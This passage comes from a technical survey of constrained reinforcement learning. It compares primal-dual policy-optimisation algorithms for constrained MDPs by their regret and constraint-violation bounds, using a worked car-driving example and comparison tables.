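$$Q(\text{start},\text{slow}) = 0.2 + 0.4\times 0.2 + 0.6\times 0.5 = 0.58.$$

The slow start is better by 0.2 on the first step alone, and its advantage grows to 0.32 in long-run value because it more often leads to a clear road.

The learner now multiplies each action's probability by an exponential factor and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

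$$\pi_{t+1}(a\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(a\mid x)\, e^{\eta Q(x,a)} .$$

With a step size of $\eta = 1$, the weights are $0.5\,e^{0.26} = 0.65$ for fast and $0.5\,e^{0.58} = 0.89$ for slow, so the probability of a fast start falls from 0.5 to 0.42. If the values stayed the same, this probability would fall to 0.04 after ten updates. Actual step sizes are much smaller, typically of order $1/\sqrt T$.

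With 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, an update changes 20,000 probabilities, each with one multiplication and one division. For a problem of this size, the largest linear program of Efroni and colleagues has two million variables. Policy optimisation still has to estimate values and visiting probabilities, but it can do so one step at a time.

Separate updates are enough because the regret of a policy splits into contributions from individual states. If $q^*(x)$ is the probability that the comparator $\pi^*$ visits state $x$, and $V$ is the total value of an episode, then

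$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\pi} = \sum_x q^*(x) \sum_a \bigl[\pi^*(a\mid x) - \pi(a\mid x)\bigr]\, Q^{\pi}(x,a).$$

A learner with low regret in every state therefore also has low regret overall.

### A bonus for reaching unfamiliar states

The formula weights each state by how often the *comparator* visits it, but the learner collects data from the states it visits itself. If a car that always starts fast reaches a clear road on 20% of its trips, and a comparator that starts slowly reaches one on 60%, then the car's mistakes on clear roads count three times as much as they would if weighted by the car's own visits.

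Luo, Wei and Lee dealt with this in 2021 by adding an exploration bonus to the long-run values. The bonus starts from a local term for each state, which is large when the learner is unsure how often it reaches that state. Suppose the car has almost always started fast, and it estimates from its data that the chance of reaching a clear road is between 0.1 and 0.3. The relative uncertainty is $(0.3-0.1)/0.3 = 0.67$. For reaching a crowd, the range is 0.7 to 0.9 and the relative uncertainty is 0.22. The local terms also scale with the number of steps and the size of the losses.

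An action's bonus includes the local terms of the states it might lead to, each multiplied by $1+1/L$ for every step between them. It is calculated with the plausible transition probabilities that make it largest. With $L=2$, the factor is 1.5. The chance of a clear road after a fast start is at most 0.3, so the bonus from the second step is $1.5\,(0.7\times0.22 + 0.3\times0.67) = 0.53$. The car has less data on slow starts. If their chance of leading to a clear road could be as high as 0.9, their bonus is 0.93, and the exponential update shifts probability towards the slow start.

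The repeated factor gives later steps more weight. In a 20-step episode, a local term from the last step is multiplied by about 2.5 in the total at the start, and the weight never exceeds 2.72, however long the episode. The extra weight covers the regret from adding a changing bonus to the values.

### Can policy optimisation control positive violation?

In 2020, Efroni and colleagues bounded strong regret and positive violation for methods based on linear programs. For their policy-optimisation method, they bounded only ordinary regret and signed violation, because a primal-dual learner can keep its multiplier steady by alternating between too much risk and too much caution. They left open whether policy optimisation could also control the stricter measures.

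Müller and colleagues showed in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) that it can, with bounds of order $T^{0.93}$. They add two terms to the Lagrangian, one that favours more random policies and one that discourages large multipliers. These terms give the game between the policy and the multiplier a single solution, which both approach instead of circling. They also move this solution away from the true optimum, and weakening them reduces the error but slows convergence. Over a million episodes, $T^{0.93}$ is about 380,000, or 0.38 per episode. This average falls to 0.1 only after about $2\times10^{14}$ episodes.

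Later that year, Stradi and colleagues lowered both bounds to $\sqrt T$ with CPD-PO (constrained primal-dual policy optimization). The algorithm uses the exponential update and bonus described above, but replaces the gradually changing multiplier with a switch. After each episode, it does the following:

1. It updates its averages and confidence widths for rewards and costs.
2. It estimates the expected cost of the policy it has just played, using the lower end of each cost interval and the average transitions.
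3. It sets the multiplier to $(L+1)/\rho$ if this estimate exceeds the threshold and to 0 otherwise.
4. It updates the policy using rewards minus penalties at this multiplier.

The multiplier depends on the latest policy, so earlier safe episodes cannot lower the penalty for a later unsafe one. For the one-step car example with ice on a random half of trips, $L = 1$ and $\rho = 0.3$, so the multiplier's high value is 6.67. The table gives the value of three policies, including penalties.

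| Probability of driving fast | Mean reward | Mean constraint value | Value at a constant $\lambda = 1$ | Value with the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 3/8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.33 |

At a constant multiplier of 1, all three policies have the same value, so a learner can alternate between always fast and always slow without any regret in the Lagrangian game. With the switch, only the best safe mixture reaches a value of 0.5, while a car that drives fast on 3/8 of its trips and slowly on the rest averages −0.75. The policy optimiser has low regret against the best safe mixture, so it can't keep alternating in this way.

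In general, the switch ensures that no policy has a higher value than the best safe one, apart from estimation errors. Each episode's regret in the Lagrangian game is then nonnegative, so gains in some episodes cannot offset losses in others. The multiplier is slightly higher than the $L/\rho$ needed to cancel any reward gained by violating the constraint. The extra $1/\rho$ makes each unit of violation lower the policy's value by at least $1/\rho$, so bounding regret in the Lagrangian game also bounds positive violation.

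With one constraint and leaving out logarithms and lower-order terms, the two bounds are

$$\frac{L^3|X|\sqrt{|A|T}}{\rho} \ \text{ for strong regret} \qquad\text{and}\qquad L^3|X|\sqrt{|A|T} \ \text{ for positive violation.}$$

The violation bound is $L^2$ times that of SV-OPS, which works with occupancy measures. For 20 steps, this is a factor of 400. With 100 states and 10 actions, the bound falls below the worst possible violation only after 16 billion episodes.

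CPD-PO also requires $\rho$, or at least a lower bound on it, as input. Suppose a safe action earns 0 with a constraint value of −0.1, and a risky one earns 1 with +0.1, so $\rho = 0.1$. With $\rho$ wrongly set to 0.5, the learner would use a multiplier of 4, which makes the risky action worth $1 - 0.4 = 0.6$, and would prefer that action in every round. The correct multiplier is 20, which makes the risky action worth −1. An estimate of $\rho$ that is too low is safe but increases the regret bound.

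### A good final policy

The bounds for CPD-PO add up errors over all episodes and do not guarantee that the final policy is close to optimal. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (2026) notes that most guarantees for primal-dual methods have this limitation. Müller and colleagues' method does converge to a good final policy, and so does a 2024 algorithm by Kitamura and colleagues, whose bounds are of order $T^{6/7}$.

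*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* achieves much lower violation with an algorithm called FlexDOME, which combines extra terms in the Lagrangian, like those of Müller and colleagues, with the shrinking safety margin mentioned earlier. To control positive violation, the margin must keep up with the learning errors in individual episodes, so it must not shrink faster than they do, whereas for signed violation it only has to offset their total. FlexDOME uses the Slater margin to cap its multipliers, so it also needs a lower bound on $\rho$.

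The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, and gives the numbers for a million episodes. All four methods assume stochastic rewards and constraints.

| Method | Strong regret | Positive violation | Converges to a good final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | $T^{0.93}$ = 380,000 | $T^{0.93}$ = 380,000 | Yes |
| Kitamura and colleagues | $T^{6/7}$ = 139,000 | $T^{6/7}$ = 139,000 | Yes |
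| CPD-PO | $\sqrt T$ = 1,000 | $\sqrt T$ = 1,000 | Not guaranteed |
| FlexDOME | $T^{5/6}$ = 100,000 | logarithmic factors only | Yes |

### Adversarial constraints with bandit feedback

The switch in CPD-PO relies on averages of past costs, which an adversary can make misleading. PDB-PS (primal-dual bandit policy search), by Stradi and colleagues, returns to a multiplier that changes gradually. It builds on *Online Learning in CMDPs* (2024), by Stradi, Germano and colleagues, which gave the first best-of-both-worlds algorithm for CMDPs. That algorithm needs full feedback and solves a convex program in every episode. PDB-PS achieves the same rates in $T$ with bandit feedback, and uses policy optimisation instead of the convex program.

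In each episode, PDB-PS does the following, here with one constraint.

1. It plays its current policy and observes the rewards and constraint values along the way.
2. It gives each visited state-action pair the loss $(1+\lambda_t) + \lambda_t g - r$, where $g$ is the observed constraint value and $r$ the reward. The first term keeps the loss from becoming negative and does not change which action is better.
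3. It adds up the losses from each visited pair to the end of the episode, and divides the sum by the highest plausible probability of visiting that pair plus a small constant. Pairs it has not visited get an estimate of 0.
4. It subtracts the exploration bonus from these loss estimates and applies the exponential update, followed by the fixed-share step.
5. It raises or lowers the multiplier in proportion to the episode's total constraint value, with a cap of $T^{1/4}$.

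The losses grow with the multiplier. At $\lambda_t = 2$ they lie between 0 and 5, and at $\lambda_t = 20$ between 0 and 41. PDB-PS therefore reduces the policy's step size whenever the range of losses reaches a new high.

The fixed-share step lets the policy return quickly to an action that has done badly for a long time. Suppose each episode changes the odds between two actions by 1%. After 10,000 episodes that favour the first action, the second would need 10,000 favourable episodes to catch up without the step. With the step and a million episodes in total, the second action's probability never falls below one in two million, and it catches up after about 1,500 favourable episodes. This quick recovery gives the policy the low interval regret that keeps the multiplier below $\Lambda = 112L^2/\rho^2$.

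The guarantees depend on whether $\rho$ is large enough for $\Lambda$ to stay below the cap of $T^{1/4}$. All violation bounds in the table are for signed violation.

| Constraint | Comparator | If $\Lambda \le T^{1/4}$ | If $\rho$ is smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Safe on average | Regret and violation of order $\Lambda\sqrt T$ | Both of order $T^{3/4}$ |
| Adversarial | Safe on average | Reward of order $\rho/(L+\rho)$ times the comparator's, violation of order $\Lambda\sqrt T$ | No reward guarantee |
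| Adversarial | Safe in every episode | Regret and violation of order $\Lambda\sqrt T$ | Both of order $T^{3/4}$ |

Even with the largest possible margin, $\rho = L$, the condition $\Lambda \le T^{1/4}$ requires $112^4$ episodes, or about 157 million.

For the comparator that is safe in every episode, the occupancy-measure method of Zhu and colleagues has stronger bounds, including one on positive violation. Unlike that method, PDB-PS handles adversarial rewards, and it needs only the rewards and costs that the learner encounters.

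### Too many states for a table

All these bounds grow with the number of states. A car whose state includes the positions of all nearby vehicles will never visit most states, so estimating each one separately is useless. Three papers from 2026 instead assume that a limited number $d$ of unknown parameters describes the problem. All three allow adversarial rewards or losses, but only the third also allows adversarial constraints.

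In a linear mixture CMDP, the transition probabilities are a weighted combination of $d$ known models. Suppose a fast start leads to a crowd with probability 0.9 in commuter traffic and 0.5 in holiday traffic, while a slow start leads to one with probability 0.5 in commuter traffic and 0.1 in holiday traffic. If the true weights are 0.75 for commuter traffic and 0.25 for holiday traffic, the probability of a crowd is 0.8 after a fast start and 0.4 after a slow one, as in the two-step trip. The learner only has to estimate the weights, so data on fast starts also improve its estimates for slow ones.

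In a linear CMDP, $d$ known features, such as the speed and the distance to the next vehicle, describe each state-action pair. Rewards, costs and transition probabilities are linear in these features, with unknown coefficients. An algorithm for this model can avoid computing over the whole set of states, whereas computation for linear mixture models may still grow with the number of states.

In March, Yu and colleagues presented PD-POWERS for linear mixture models with adversarial rewards, full reward feedback and a fixed, known constraint. When $d$ is at least of order $L^{7/2}/\rho^2$, regret and signed violation are both of order $d\sqrt{L^3T}$, which is the best possible rate for regret even without a constraint. For $L=20$ steps and a margin of $\rho=2$, this requires about 9,000 parameters. With fewer parameters, a regret term of order $L^5\sqrt T/\rho^2$ can dominate.

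### Why strong duality fails when rewards change

CPD-PO uses strong duality, the fact that, at a suitable multiplier, no policy has a higher value than the best safe one. This separates regret from violation in every episode. If rewards change, the argument still works within a single episode, but the best safe policy is then the best one for that episode's rewards.

Suppose there are two safe roads, and a coin toss before each trip determines which one gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0. Always taking the same road earns 0.5 per trip on average. When the learner picks the road with reward 1, it beats this average by 0.5 without violating any constraint, which strong duality would rule out if rewards were fixed. The argument holds again if we compare the learner with the better road on each trip, but this comparator always earns 1. The learner chooses before it knows the result of the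 toss, so its regret against this comparator is $T/2$ on average.

PD-POWERS therefore keeps the fixed comparator and bounds the multiplier by analysing its drift, meaning how its square changes from one episode to the next. Let $\eta$ be the multiplier's step size and $\alpha$ the policy's. Leaving out smaller terms, Yu and colleagues show that

$$\tfrac12\bigl(\lambda_{t+1}^2 - \lambda_t^2\bigr) \;\le\; \eta\,\bigl(2L^2 - \rho\lambda_t\bigr) + \frac{\eta}{\alpha}\bigl(D_t - D_{t+1}\bigr).$$

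$D_t$ measures how far the learner's policy is from a policy with slack $\rho$. The first term on the right is negative when $\lambda_t$ exceeds $2L^2/\rho$, which is 400 for $L = 20$ steps and slack $\rho = 2$. Over a long stretch, the differences $D_t - D_{t+1}$ largely cancel, leaving only the distance at the start. A multiplier far above $2L^2/\rho$ must therefore eventually fall, whatever the rewards are.

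That distance, $D_t$, can still be arbitrarily large if the learner almost never takes an action that the safe policy takes. PD-POWERS prevents this by mixing a $1/T$ share of uniformly random play into the policy in every episode. With 10 actions and a million episodes, $D_t$ is then at most about 16 per step.

### From $T^{3/4}$ to $\sqrt T$ in linear CMDPs

Mixing in random play creates a new difficulty in linear CMDPs. The learner estimates the transitions by regression on its own value estimates, which depend on the same data. Its confidence intervals must therefore hold for every value function the algorithm might produce, and they widen as the number of possible value functions grows.

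Without mixing, the exponential update depends only on the sum of past value estimates, which about $d^2$ numbers can describe no matter how many episodes it covers. Each mixing step adds a separate term to the policy. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, show that after $n$ mixing steps, the logarithm of the number of value functions to consider is of order $n^2d^2$. The confidence widths grow with the square root of this logarithm, so they are proportional to $n$.

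Their algorithm, which came before PD-POWERS and inspired its multiplier update, compromises by mixing only once every $T^{3/4}$ episodes, or about 32 times in a million episodes. Since $n$ is of order $T^{1/4}$, the usual $\sqrt T$ becomes $T^{3/4}$ for both regret and signed violation. Mixing less often would keep the intervals narrower but give the multiplier more time to grow between mixing steps. The algorithm handles adversarial losses with full feedback and stochastic costs with bandit feedback, and it assumes a positive Slater margin.

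In October, Yu, Wei and Lee (2026) removed the mixing step and achieved a $\sqrt T$ rate in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*. They use the exponential penalty from convex optimisation and subtract a small amount from the recorded violation in each episode. In their drift analysis, this subtraction replaces both the slack $\rho$ and the distance $D_t$, so the algorithm needs neither a Slater margin nor random play. The policy update uses the sum of all value estimates since the last restart, with a step size that adapts to the multipliers so far.

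The exponential penalty could also have widened the confidence intervals, because the count of value functions depends on the logarithm of the largest possible multiplier. Without a cap, this logarithm could be of order $T$. Yu and colleagues cap the multiplier at $T^8$, whose logarithm is only about 111 for a million episodes, and prove that with high probability the multiplier never reaches the cap.

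This algorithm also allows adversarial constraints, with full feedback and a comparator that is safe in every episode. A variant that records only positive violations has a bound of order $\sqrt T$ on positive violation. For $d$ features, the bounds are of order

$$\sqrt{d^3L^4T} + \sqrt{dL^5T} + d^3L^4 .$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 10 features and 20 steps this becomes informative after about 11 million episodes, regardless of the number of states. Total computation grows with $T^2$ because each value estimate uses all earlier episodes. For 10 actions and a million episodes, it takes on the order of $2\times10^{16}$ operations.

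### Comparison with occupancy-measure methods

The October algorithm also applies to finite CMDPs, since a table is a linear model with one feature for each state-action pair. With full feedback on the losses, policy optimisation therefore needs no Slater margin there either. But a problem with 100 states and 10 actions needs 1,000 features, which makes the last term of the bound alone $1.6\times10^{14}$. For finite problems with adversarial losses and constraints, Yu and colleagues list a 2026 algorithm by Roy and Das with $\sqrt T$ regret and positive violation.

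The table compares the best rates in $T$ and $\rho$ among the methods discussed here. In the fourth row, each method's target is a different fraction of a different comparator's reward.

| Setting | Occupancy measures | Policy optimisation | Not matched by policy optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic rewards and constraint | OptCMDP: $\sqrt T$ strong regret and positive violation | CPD-PO: same rates | Works without knowing $\rho$ |
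| Adversarial rewards, stochastic constraint, bandit feedback | SV-OPS, WC-OPS: $\sqrt T$ regret and positive violation | PDB-PS: $\sqrt T/\rho^2$ regret and signed violation, or $T^{3/4}$ | Bound on positive violation; rates independent of $\rho$ |
| Stochastic constraint, very low violation | MA-OPS: no violation, regret of order $\sqrt T/\rho$ plus a constant, with a known safe policy | FlexDOME: near-constant positive violation, $T^{5/6}$ strong regret, stochastic rewards | Zero violation; $\sqrt T$ regret |
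| Adversarial constraint, fraction of the comparator's reward | WC-OPS: $\sqrt T$ $\alpha$-regret and signed violation | PDB-PS: $\sqrt T/\rho^2$ for both | Rates independent of $\rho$ |
| Adversarial constraint, comparator safe in every episode, full feedback on costs | Zhu and colleagues: $\sqrt T$ regret and positive violation, stochastic rewards | Yu and colleagues: same rates, also for adversarial losses and large state spaces | Bandit feedback on rewards |
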